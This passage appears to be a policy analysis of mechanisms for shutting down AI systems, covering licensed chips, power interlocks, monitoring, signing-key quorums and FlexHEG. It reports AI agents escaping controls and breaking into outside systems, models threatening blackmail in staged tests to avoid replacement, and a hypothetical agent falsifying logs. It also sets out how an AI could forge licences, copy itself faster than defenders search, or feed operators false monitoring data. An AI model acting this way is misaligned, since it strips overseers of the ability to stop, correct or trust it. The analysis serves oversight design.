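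CSIS also reports critics' doubts that tracking would achieve much. States might be able to fake the location signals, and a chip that doesn't respond may be off or in an isolated data centre. Even an accurate location doesn't reveal who is using the chip. A chip in Singapore could be used by an American university or, over the internet, by a Chinese military contractor.

The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval negotiators needed, and that the act was one of three bills they had agreed to include. This version would have the Commerce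 Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

Nvidia has meanwhile moved towards tracking. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to verify where their chips are with its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia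 chips into China, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

Fleet Intelligence verifies the location of chips and doesn't turn them off, so requiring it doesn't reverse Nvidia's position on kill switches. But in 2025 Nvidia defended software features by saying they were optional and under the user's control, and Fleet Intelligence will no longer be optional for these customers.

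### Who may order a stop, and when

Even if a shutdown switch were secure against hackers, someone would still have the authority to use it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. As evidence of public concern, they cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

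The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 shows why all three questions matter. The Commerce Department made the decision, using export controls. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the government had never before used these controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic cooperated instead of going to court, so no judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government hadn't published the order.

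Americans also lost access, although the order didn't cover them. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the shutdown hurt the people defending computer systems against attack, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that all software has vulnerabilities, and asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American AI companies whenever someone finds a vulnerability. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority for the order was plausible but, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), argued that the United States has no coherent legal framework for when to use this power or by what standard.

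None of this proves that the government abused its power. It had a security concern, and it lifted the controls within three weeks. But a government that wanted to punish a company could have sent much the same letter, and outsiders would have had a hard time telling the difference. Such a government might not even need to send a letter, because a company that knows officials can turn off its main product has a good reason to avoid annoying them.

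A licence would make this worse. Anthropic could at least have risked severe penalties and kept its models running while it asked a court to block the order. A company with licensed chips would have to win its case before the licences expired. If the US government controlled the licences, foreign hospitals and banks using those chips would also depend on its goodwill, including during a trade dispute.

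### Would narrower powers help?

Advocates of shutdown powers reply that the law can limit them. Rasser wants a trusted, standard process for assessing the security risks of advanced models, and proportionate remedies. The June case suggests this is feasible. On 26 June, two weeks after the original order, the government let Anthropic give a limited set of vetted users access to Mythos 5. If the government had started with a similar restriction, some of the people using the model for defence might have kept their access throughout.

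Any careful process for ordering a shutdown risks being too slow. Lieu's office says OpenAI's models operated unchecked across the internet for four days before anyone stopped them, so a process that took a week would have finished too late. One compromise is to let an official order an immediate stop that expires after, say, three days unless a judge extends it. This would limit the damage from a mistaken or malicious order.

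An expiry date is a useful safeguard on an ordinary shutdown order, because the system comes back on when the order expires. But when a chip licence expires, the chip stays off until somebody signs a new one. The law would have to require the authority to keep renewing licences unless it could show a good reason not to, and the chip's owner would need a quick way to enforce that. Requiring several independent key holders to sign wouldn't solve this problem, because it would make licences harder to issue.

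Legal limits also bind only a government that obeys them. Narrow powers will be fairly reassuring to people who trust courts to restrain officials, but people who expect a future government to ignore the courts will prefer that the switch didn't exist.

### Which mechanisms have which problems

Buyers' distrust is mainly a problem for licensed chips. Buyers expect to keep using the chips they buy, but a licence leaves an outside authority in control after the sale. A power interlock can belong to the data centre's owner, and a monitoring system like OpenAI's belongs to the developer, so neither requires a chip buyer to trust a foreign government. However, the June shutdown still gave Europeans a reason to distrust American AI services.

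Shutdown mechanisms other than licensed chips can also be attacked. An interlock that works only from inside the building is hard for a distant hacker to attack, but one that depends on a regular signal from an authority has much the same weakness as a licensed chip. Automatic shutdown is also vulnerable, since anyone who could cause false alarms could interrupt the service.

Governments could misuse any of these mechanisms, and the June order shows that they don't need special equipment to do it. A government can order a company to use whatever switch the company has. Licensing differs because the authority can stop the chips without the company's cooperation, which is also the main reason its supporters want it.

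All of them also lack a single switch that is easy to find, but licensing comes closest to solving that problem. If every advanced chip needed a signature from the same authority, officials wouldn't have to find each owner in an emergency, but they could also stop thousands of unrelated businesses by mistake. Kahana's prepared actions avoid that danger because many companies hold the switches, but officials would have to reach and persuade those companies while the system was still running.

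## Whether a capable AI could defeat or avoid the mechanisms

An AI system may work against officials while they try to shut it down. It might break the mechanism, for instance by forging a chip licence, or run somewhere the mechanism doesn't reach, such as on a chip with no licence check. A working mechanism might also never receive the signal to stop the AI because nobody has noticed a problem.

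| Mechanism | Breaking it | Running out of its reach | No signal to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed chips | A serious risk, because everything depends on signatures and keys | A serious risk until nearly all capable chips need licences | A lost message stops the chip, but an unsuspecting authority keeps renewing |
| Power interlock | Hard from a distance if no software can override it | A serious risk, because it covers one site | A risk if its sensors or its heartbeat wrongly report that all is well |
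| Network cutoff | Hard from a distance if it physically disconnects every cable | Useless against copies that have already left | The same risk as for a power interlock |
| Automatic shutdown by monitoring | A risk, because the monitor is software | A serious risk on computers that nobody monitors | The main weakness |

### What the chip's designer admits

Petrie's design, with thousands of security blocks on each chip, is the most detailed proposal for a licensed chip, and Petrie lists attacks that might defeat it. Some require physical access, such as interfering with a chip's circuits, extracting secrets from it, or altering it at the factory. Others could be carried out remotely, including attacks on logical flaws, on the cryptography, or on the computers that hold the authoriser's signing keys. An AI system with no human helpers or robots would be limited to the remote attacks, so it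 would have fewer options than a hostile government.

The thousands of blocks mainly protect against physical attacks, since someone who tampers with one block would still have to defeat all the others. Someone who steals the private key can sign unlimited licences, and every block that trusts the key will accept them. Petrie calls this a complete bypass of the off-switch. The suggested protections are certified security hardware for storing the keys, quorum approval, and different keys for different batches of chips.

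Separate keys limit the damage only if the batches are small. Petrie's goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. If an authority divided a million chips into 100 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 chips, enough to defeat that goal. The authority would need well over 100 keys to stay below the limit, and it would have to protect all of them.

Outsiders also have to trust that the chips match the published design. Petrie wants auditors to check the final design, then take apart a sample of finished chips and photograph their circuits. If 1% of the chips had been altered, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.95. If one in 10,000 had been altered, the same sample would include one only about 3% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good check only against widespread tampering,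 which is the kind Petrie worries about.

How the authoriser decides who gets a licence is outside the paper's scope. If the authoriser approved a dangerous system, the design could work exactly as Petrie intends and still keep that system running.

### When AI finds weaknesses in the cryptography

Digital signatures are hard to forge only while nobody knows a shortcut for solving the mathematical problems behind them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found existing flaws in the mathematics of some of the cryptography behind internet security. The companies are keeping their methods secret and said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public.

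They didn't name the affected cryptography. Neither did the US government, and Soghoian (2026) complained about its silence in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The best public clue is an advisory that the National Security Agency (NSA) published on 2 December. It tells operators of sensitive government systems which older methods to look for and replace. From that list, Valsorda (2026) infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common basis for signatures, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

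Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, is inferring this from the guidance, which doesn't state it. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance doesn't describe any of the listed methods as broken or weakened, and that none of them had approval for national security systems. In a separate statement, US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

The uncertainty matters for licensed chips because Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme. Petrie doesn't specify the size of the curve. The NSA still accepts larger curves as a stopgap, so a builder could use ECDSA for now. But if Valsorda is right, a chip built around a 256-bit curve might someday accept forged licences.

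A fail-closed design wouldn't help against a forged licence. It protects against a missing licence, but a good forgery would pass as a valid one. Having thousands of blocks wouldn't help either if they all used the same kind of signature.

### ML-DSA is still standing

An obvious replacement is ML-DSA, a US signature standard meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. It relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, days before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic also published results on lattices, including a new quantum attack on some structured lattices of the kind ML-DSA uses.

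The attack doesn't break ML-DSA. Anthropic had shared the work in advance with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than the best known methods, which were already far beyond practical reach. Against even the weakest version of ML-DSA, it would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number 302 digits long. It would also need a large quantum computer, which nobody has.

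Anthropic's result is that enlarging each structured component of the standards would raise their security against quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. ML-DSA instead keeps those components at a fixed size and reaches higher security levels by using more of them. Anthropic also reported finding no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

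NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to switch to them faster. Valsorda likewise thinks ML-DSA is doing fine, and according to the joint statement, the weaknesses the two companies found don't affect ML-DSA.

Still, CIRG expects the lattice attack to improve soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Matishak and Martin report that Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". So ML-DSA looks like a much better choice than a 256-bit curve for a chip being designed now, but it isn't guaranteed to stay secure for the chip's lifetime.

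The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA on a 256-bit curve. For a chip with 1,000 blocks, each round of licences would grow from 64 kilobytes to about 2.4 megabytes, which is still easy to send. The circuit that checks the signatures is likely to be a bigger problem. If it were ten times the size of Petrie's, 10,000 blocks would use about 4.5% of the transistors on an H100, instead of roughly 0.5%, so a designer might reasonably settle for fewer blocks.

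### A lock that nobody can change

Petrie's design fixes the public key in the silicon, so nobody can change it, by accident or on purpose, after the chip leaves the factory. But if the key or the method turns out to be weak, replacing it requires replacing the chip.

Cryptographers generally advise designing systems so that their algorithms can be replaced. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes the ability to replace algorithms, including those in hardware, without compromising security or interrupting operations. CIRG also recommends making individual methods quick to replace. The NSA warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to "costly hardware replacement".

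A licensed chip that relied only on ECDSA might also become common just as the US government finished replacing ECDSA in its most important systems. On CNAS's schedule, suitably protected chips might not have been widespread until early 2032, and a presidential order from June 2026 requires quantum-resistant signatures on those government systems by 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems sooner, in the first half of 2027.

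A chip that accepted new keys and algorithms would be easier to repair, but the update system would give attackers another target. Petrie's mixture of blocks on one chip would avoid that. Some blocks could use quantum-resistant signatures from the start, and others could use AES-256, a standard encryption method. If forgers learned to satisfy three quarters of the blocks, the remaining quarter should still spoil the chip's calculations. The December news makes this part of Petrie's paper look wise, though it could easily have seemed excessive in 2025.

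But each alternative has a weakness. The blocks that use no cryptography, for example, become less secure with use, because every licence uses up some of their secret data. Petrie estimates that after five years of monthly licences, one of these blocks would resist forgery for about another year.

Mixing also depends on choosing sound methods, and the less common ones have had less scrutiny. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had broken two small test keys for HAWK, a signature method under consideration as a US standard. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) stresses that this affected no system in use, though a chip designer who had picked HAWK for variety would still have had reason for concern. Anthropic's release also included a better attack on a shortened form of AES-128, but that too is far from practical.

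### What a proof can guarantee

AI can also help the defence. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such a proof can cover all the inputs in a defined range, whereas testing can try only some of a program's possible inputs.

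Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases the code needed patching before the proof could succeed.

A security block seems a very good candidate for this kind of proof because it is small, its job is simple, and a mistake in it may be permanent. Engineers could try to prove that a block never does its work when its allowance is zero, and that only a valid signature raises the allowance. They could do the same for the software that carries out a stop, such as OpenAI's Control Room, or for the decision logic in a power interlock. Checking the design before making the chip would partly answer Nvidia's complaint that a flaw in a hardware switch could be impossible to fix.

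However, a proof covers only what it states. For example, one of Anthropic's results rules out memory errors in certain test programs for a library used with RISC-V chips, but only for programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size. The guarantee is strong for those programs but doesn't extend to other programs built with the library.

The specification can be wrong too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes describing the system correctly and deciding what to prove about it. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but they are surely right. Engineers could prove that a breaker opens whenever the monitoring score exceeds 0.9, but the proof wouldn't help if a dangerous system scored 0.6. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*,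 is very optimistic about the field but gains little confidence in a system from hearing that it has been "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean so many different things.

For a licensed chip, a proof of the block's logic would leave at least these risks:

- Mathematicians or AI models might find a weakness in the signature method, which the proof simply assumes is secure.
- The finished chip might differ from the design that the engineers verified.
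- Someone might physically interfere with the chip.
- A thief might take the signing keys, or the authority might approve a dangerous system.

Another concern is that people may not fully trust the AI that writes the proof. The proof checker addresses most of this concern because it rejects a false step whoever wrote it, but it can't determine whether the theorem is the one people needed. If Claude writes both the specification and the proof, a person still has to read the specification, which is much shorter than the proof.

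### Moving faster than the search

Shutting down the computers an AI system was running on doesn't stop it if it has moved to others. Colgan and colleagues restrict their analysis of power cuts to agents that can't quickly set themselves up elsewhere. They write that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if a system can do that faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They think some agents can already transfer rapidly to almost any device.

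Suppose each copy of an AI system needs three hours to set up another. If defenders can find each copy and cut its power within two hours of its starting, it has no time to make another. If they need seven hours, each copy makes two more before it is shut down, so the number of copies keeps growing even if the defenders stop every copy at seven hours.

A faster breaker would barely help the second group of defenders. If they spend six hours and fifty minutes of the seven hours finding the copy and agreeing to act, cutting the last ten minutes to one second still leaves them far too slow. They would do better to improve the search or make copying harder. This also strengthens the case for cutting the network early.

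Whether a developer can stop an AI that has moved to another computer depends on what has moved. An AI agent is often a fairly light program that sends requests to a large model running in someone else's data centre. The program might run on almost any computer, but the developer can still stop it by refusing to answer its requests. The developer loses this control if the agent has taken a complete copy of the model. Colgan and colleagues' remark about almost any device is more plausible for the light program, or for a small model, than for a complete copy of the largest models.

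### The chips already out there

A complete copy of a model needs suitable chips to run, and people have already bought millions that have no licence check. The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped about 3.8 million data-centre chips in 2023, and Nvidia's sales have grown greatly since. Not all of these chips are powerful enough for the largest models, and owners will retire many of them over the next few years. But a licensing scheme that began tomorrow would be unable to stop a very large number of existing chips.

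Once every new chip has security blocks, older chips' share of total computing power could shrink quickly. This would reduce the risk that someone trains the world's most powerful model on old hardware, but it would help less against a runaway copy of an AI, which doesn't need a large share of the world's computing power.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model released in 2024, on up to 16,000 H100 chips. It also released a compressed version that fits on a single server, which typically holds eight. That is a 2,000-fold difference, though the ratio varies between models and the largest ones in 2026 may well need several servers. A company needs many more to serve millions of users, but a system trying only to keep running would not need that extra capacity.

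Petrie's target of 10,000 chips makes sense as a way to block the secret training of a frontier model. But the same 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies of Llama 3.1 405B, at eight chips each, and even the 2,400 chips in the smuggling case that CNAS described could run 300. A licensing scheme could therefore meet Petrie's target and still leave enough chips to run many copies of a system that somebody else had already trained.

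Chips outside the scheme's definition are another gap. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of the company's terms. A licence requirement that covered only data-centre chips would miss gaming chips, as well as chips from any country that didn't take part. According to Axios, CNAS has suggested that countries with access to licensed chips "would need to coordinate" so that all cutting-edge AI chips have the mechanism.

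Licensing currently covers no chips. If every chip capable of running the system needed a licence, the system would gain nothing by moving to another chip, because that chip would need a licence too. Power interlocks could prevent such an escape only if every suitable building in the world had one. Monitoring couldn't prevent it, because a developer's monitor covers only the developer's own computers. Licensing therefore has the most to gain from universal coverage.

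### When everything looks fine

An AI system can avoid shutdown without breaking or escaping the switch if nobody wants to use it. Colgan and colleagues describe two ways a system could avoid shutdown without bribing or threatening anyone. It might feed its operators false monitoring data, so that they conclude nothing is wrong, or it might compromise the computers that would carry out the shutdown order, so that the order has no effect.

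Fail-closed designs deal well with the lost order, since a hostile system that blocked their messages would only shut itself down.

If an AI falsely reassures the licensing authority, the authority will renew the licence and the chip will keep running. People could not look closely at each renewal either. With Petrie's figure of two licences a day for each of a chip's 1,000 blocks, a company with 100,000 chips would need 200 million licences a day. Software would have to approve nearly all of them, stopping only when someone told it to. Automatic renewal would therefore be little better against false reassurance than a shutdown button, which also works only if someone decides to use it.

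Automatic shutdown is the most vulnerable to monitoring failures because it relies entirely on the monitor. Anthropic's monitoring missed half of a set of designed attacks in every trial. Axios reports that METR, an outside evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched.

Some signals are much harder to fake. Equipment outside the servers can measure how much electricity they draw or how much data leaves the building, and the AI system needn't have any way to write to that equipment. These measurements could reveal that a supposedly idle hall of servers is drawing full power, or that an isolated network has suddenly started sending data. They can't show whether a calculation is harmless, so an interlock that relies on them will miss subtle trouble, but it doesn't have to depend on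 the AI system's own reports.

### Today's agents and stronger ones

How much these mechanisms' weaknesses matter depends on how capable the AI is. AI systems have already coordinated against human limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to break into Hugging Face. In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests.

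Some incidents have required less skill. The Office of Rep. Lieu contrasts the Hugging Face break-in with three cases in which Anthropic's models got into outside companies' systems. In those cases, a supplier had left the models with internet access they shouldn't have had. People had assumed the models didn't have this access, and no shutdown mechanism failed in any of the three cases.

People were still able to stop these systems. Once the developers looked, they knew which models were involved and could turn them off. A power interlock or a network cutoff would have been a good backup, though the same devices might fail against a much more capable system.

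*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". Shutdown mechanisms are useful in the first kind, where a switch that works in one building, or on most chips, can shorten the incident and reduce the damage. If regaining control is impossible, no switch will help, and Gruetzemacher wants immediate investment in making society harder for an AI to attack.

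Nobody can say in advance which kind a new model would cause. A system that could forge licences, hide from its monitors and copy itself faster than people could search would defeat all the mechanisms at once. There is no public evidence that any system can do all this, but after the cryptography results, it would be rash to assume that the mathematical part is beyond AI.

### What nobody has measured

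Researchers don't yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios. Public tests cover parts of this question. The UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench in 2025, a set of tasks that measure skills a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power. El-Hadedy's prototype gate rejected every altered or repeated job, but El-Hadedy had prepared those jobs beforehand, and they didn't change after a rejection. The trials of Anthropic's monitoring measure only detection.

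No finished chip with Petrie's security blocks exists, so no published test appears to have put a capable AI model against one. Nor does anyone seem to have tested a sealed power interlock on a working hall of AI servers while a model tried to keep them running. The most important missing measurement may be how long a search takes compared with a move.

A company could fairly safely measure how long it takes to find and cut off a program hidden on its own network. It could hide a harmless program there, tell the security team only that it was there, and time their response. If they took two days, the company would know that it should not buy a faster shutdown switch next.

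## Whether the mechanisms survive compromised operators and key holders

A company that times its search for a hidden program learns how fast an honest security team can work. The exercise doesn't test what happens if a manager tells the team to stop looking, or if a technician takes money to leave one machine out of the search. A shutdown mechanism could resist every attack by software and still fail because someone tricked, threatened or bribed the person with the key.

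### Who has to stay trustworthy

| Who | Licensed chips | Power and network cutoffs | Automatic shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip maker | Must build the licence check as designed | Plays no part | Plays little part |
| Licence issuer | Must refuse dangerous users and renew for everyone else | Matters only if the cutoff waits for its heartbeat | Plays no part |
| Data-centre staff | Must not alter or move the chips | Must not bypass the cutoff or reconnect the site early | Must not run work on unmonitored machines |
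| Monitoring team | Must warn the issuer of trouble | Must warn whoever controls the cutoff | Must choose sound thresholds and leave the monitor on |
| Inspector | Must report altered or missing chips | Must report broken seals | Must report gaps in coverage |

How much harm one person could do alone matters more than how many people a mechanism depends on. Licensing depends on the most people, but it isn't the weakest for that reason. A dishonest technician might disable a building's power interlock, and nobody would know until the next inspection. That technician couldn't sign a chip licence, but someone at the licensing authority could perhaps sign licences for every chip in the country. Licensing therefore replaces many people who could each do limited harm with a few who could do a great deal.

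*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes governing AI agents partly through signed licences, and it treats whoever holds the signing key as the real governing authority. It calls custody of the key "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail". Under this proposal, hardware can record which model ran and how much computation it used, but people elsewhere have to judge whether the model did any harm. Better hardware therefore wouldn't remove the need for a trustworthy signer.

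Inspectors are also hard to do without. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, including all three that propose offline licensing through firmware.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose shutting down a whole facility as a last resort. They expect this to be reliable because the operator could cut power to all the chips from a single point. But they assess only technical feasibility, so they don't consider what happens if the operator refuses.

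### Four failures with one cause

Colgan and colleagues describe four failures: the developer is unwilling, unable or compromised, or no agreement is reached in time. If each had an independent one in ten chance of happening in an emergency, all four would coincide by chance in only one emergency in 10,000. But a capable AI system could cause all four by influencing the same group of people, and Colgan and colleagues call this combination "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange".

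Any one of the four problems could keep the system running, and together they are worse because fixing one leaves the others. A board could replace a chief executive who is unwilling to shut the system down with one who is willing, but the new executive would read the same falsified logs and see no reason to act.

In the Brown University paper's example of a rogue cybersecurity agent, the company's staff are compromised operators even though they haven't taken bribes or broken any rules. The agent falsifies its logs, creates new accounts under its operator's verified billing relationship, and describes the payments it extracts as consulting fees.

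A chip licence can stop a system when its developer is unwilling or unable to, but it does not protect against falsified monitoring. Disagreement among officials stops the system if they must agree to renew the licence, but lets it keep running if software renews the licence automatically unless they agree to intervene.

The evidence that AI systems could manipulate people in this way is still limited. In staged tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced. No well-documented public case shows an AI system coercing a real person into leaving it on. Deception is less speculative, because agents have already used accounts their operators didn't know about.

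### Three signatures or four

The standard protection against a corrupt key holder is quorum approval. Suppose five people hold keys, and a licence is valid only if at least three of them sign it. Anyone who wants a false renewal has to corrupt three holders. Stopping the chips also takes three people, because if only two refuse, the other three can still sign.

If renewal requires signatures from four of five key holders, a false renewal takes four corrupt holders, but two refusals are enough to stop the chips. In general, with *n* holders and *k* required signatures, a false renewal takes *k* corrupt holders and a shutdown takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals.

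| Signatures required from five holders | Corrupt holders needed for a false renewal | Refusals needed to stop the chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

With five key holders, the number of signatures needed for renewal and the number of missing signatures that triggers a shutdown always add up to six, so requiring another signature makes a false renewal harder but a shutdown easier. The chips will stop whether or not the holders who refuse to sign are right. If renewal takes four signatures, two alert holders could stop a hostile AI that had fooled the other three, but two holders working for a business rival could also stop an innocent company, as could two who were too ill to sign.

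Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that enough are corrupt to sign a false renewal is about 0.12% if the rule requires three signatures and 0.003% if it requires four. Suppose instead that all the holders are honest, but each has a 5% chance of failing to sign any particular renewal, again independently. The chance of an accidental shutdown at each renewal is then 0.12% under the three-signature rule and 2.3% under the four-signature rule. With monthly renewals, the three-signature rule would cause an accidental shutdown about once every 72 years on average, and the four-signature rule would cause one a little more than once every four years. With daily renewals, the four-signature rule would cause about eight a year.

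The effect is the opposite for a stop button. If several people must sign an order to shut a system down, requiring another signature makes both rightful and wrongful shutdowns harder. Whether more signatures make a system safer therefore depends on what the signatures authorize.

These calculations also assume that the holders fail independently. Five honest people who rely on the same falsified report may all sign, and if one supplier made all their signing equipment, a single flaw could affect all five. A good quorum needs holders with different employers, equipment and sources of information, which is harder to arrange than giving out five keys.

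### The two-person rule and the coded locks

The US military has divided control of its nuclear weapons for decades. Under its two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each person present must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also requires a second crew in a different centre.

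Many US nuclear weapons also have locks, called permissive action links, which keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, where allied troops worked close to the weapons.

Practice seems to have fallen short of the rules. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had left the missile locks on a trivial default code until 1977, because commanders worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. He said the crews' checklist included confirming that nobody had changed the code. The Air Force disputes this account.

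In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several groups should have checked the missiles, but about a day and a half passed before anyone realised the warheads were real. Having several groups of checkers didn't help much because each assumed that the one before had done its job.

The two-person rule also covers only how people carry out a nuclear launch order, which the president alone can give. In 1973, an Air Force major named Harold Hering asked during training how a crew could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. A licensing quorum would have the same weakness if five key holders all took instructions from one minister.

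Still, the United States has never had an unauthorised nuclear launch. The controls may have been good enough despite their flaws, or perhaps nobody ever seriously tried to get past them.

AI licensing would be harder in one respect, because the key holders would have to unlock the chips repeatedly. Nuclear weapons sit unused nearly all the time, so they can stay locked on an ordinary day, but AI chips earn money only while they run. If Blair is right, commanders weakened a lock that they might need to open once. A licensing authority would be under pressure every month to relax its checks.

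### Spreading the keys among countries

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, is a proposal for AI chips that rival countries could all trust. It grew out of an idea by David Dalrymple, who developed it with James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the main reports.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small guarantee processor, which would monitor all the data and instructions going in and out. The processor could confirm how someone had used the chip, such as how much computation went into training a model, without revealing the owner's secrets. It could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that exceeds some limit.

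If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. They want the enclosure to withstand even determined governments. They also want the whole design to be open source so that each country's experts can look for back doors.

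Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs that don't trust each other's factories could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device. The device would lock if the two processors gave different answers. This applies the two-person rule to hardware, and they think it might be affordable if it only raised the cost of the security from, say, 5% of the device's cost to 10%.

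They would also have a representative of each bloc watch production, and test a random sample of one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. If a batch contained 1,000 altered devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be less than 10%.

### Who can hold the chips hostage

A country might accept the hardware and still worry about who controls the rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, the approvers would be major states or groups of states, and all of them would have to sign any new set of rules. Each set would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without a current set would lock. If the approvers couldn't all agree on new rules, a smaller group of them, such as a majority, could extend the old ones.

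With five approvers, one country could therefore block a new rule, but stopping everybody's chips would take three. This is a clever way to avoid choosing a single row of the quorum table. It works less well with three approvers, because two of them could refuse an extension until the third met their demands.

Aarne and Petrie describe a more worrying possibility, in which one country finds a way around the rules on its own chips and then refuses to sign for anyone else. If its signature were required, other countries' chips would stop while its own kept running. The majority extension is partly a defence against this.

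However, extensions make cheating possible. Approvers could all sign stricter rules in public, and then a few could secretly extend the old rules for some of their own data centres. One suggested remedy is to keep each approver's key inside a device that numbers every signature and won't produce two that conflict. The details still need research.

Ordinary voting is another option, but major states would probably insist on enough votes for a veto. (Aarne and Petrie put this at *n* − *k* votes, but that many refusals would still leave *k* signatures, so a veto takes one more.)

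For licences that apply to particular users, they suggest that a signature from any one of several major states might be enough (the top row of the quorum table). This protects a chip's owner very well from a hostile government, because every state on the list would have to refuse before the chip stopped. It gives the least protection against a corrupt signer, because a dangerous user needs to win over only one. The right number of signatures depends on whether a country fears hostile governments or corrupt signers more.

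A fallback could make refusals less drastic. A chip whose rules had expired might still run in small clusters or use models the authorities had already approved as safe, instead of locking completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. The fallback would be very hard to build into early versions, and a mistake in its rules would be difficult to correct later.

They also consider an agreement in which the devices confirm what each country is doing without enforcing anything. They think this would probably be more stable, because if one side cheated, the others could respond immediately instead of having to unlock their own chips first. It would also give governments little new power to abuse. But it wouldn't stop a dangerous system, so it is an alternative to a shutdown mechanism.

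### From the original idea to a working device

Dalrymple's original vision was more ambitious: the chips would enforce agreed rules by themselves, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably infeasible for early versions. They think nobody could justify that much trust in a new device, so inspectors would have to visit occasionally, and somebody would have to keep a register of owners and locations. Early versions would therefore still require trust in inspectors, which FlexHEG as first envisioned might have made unnecessary.

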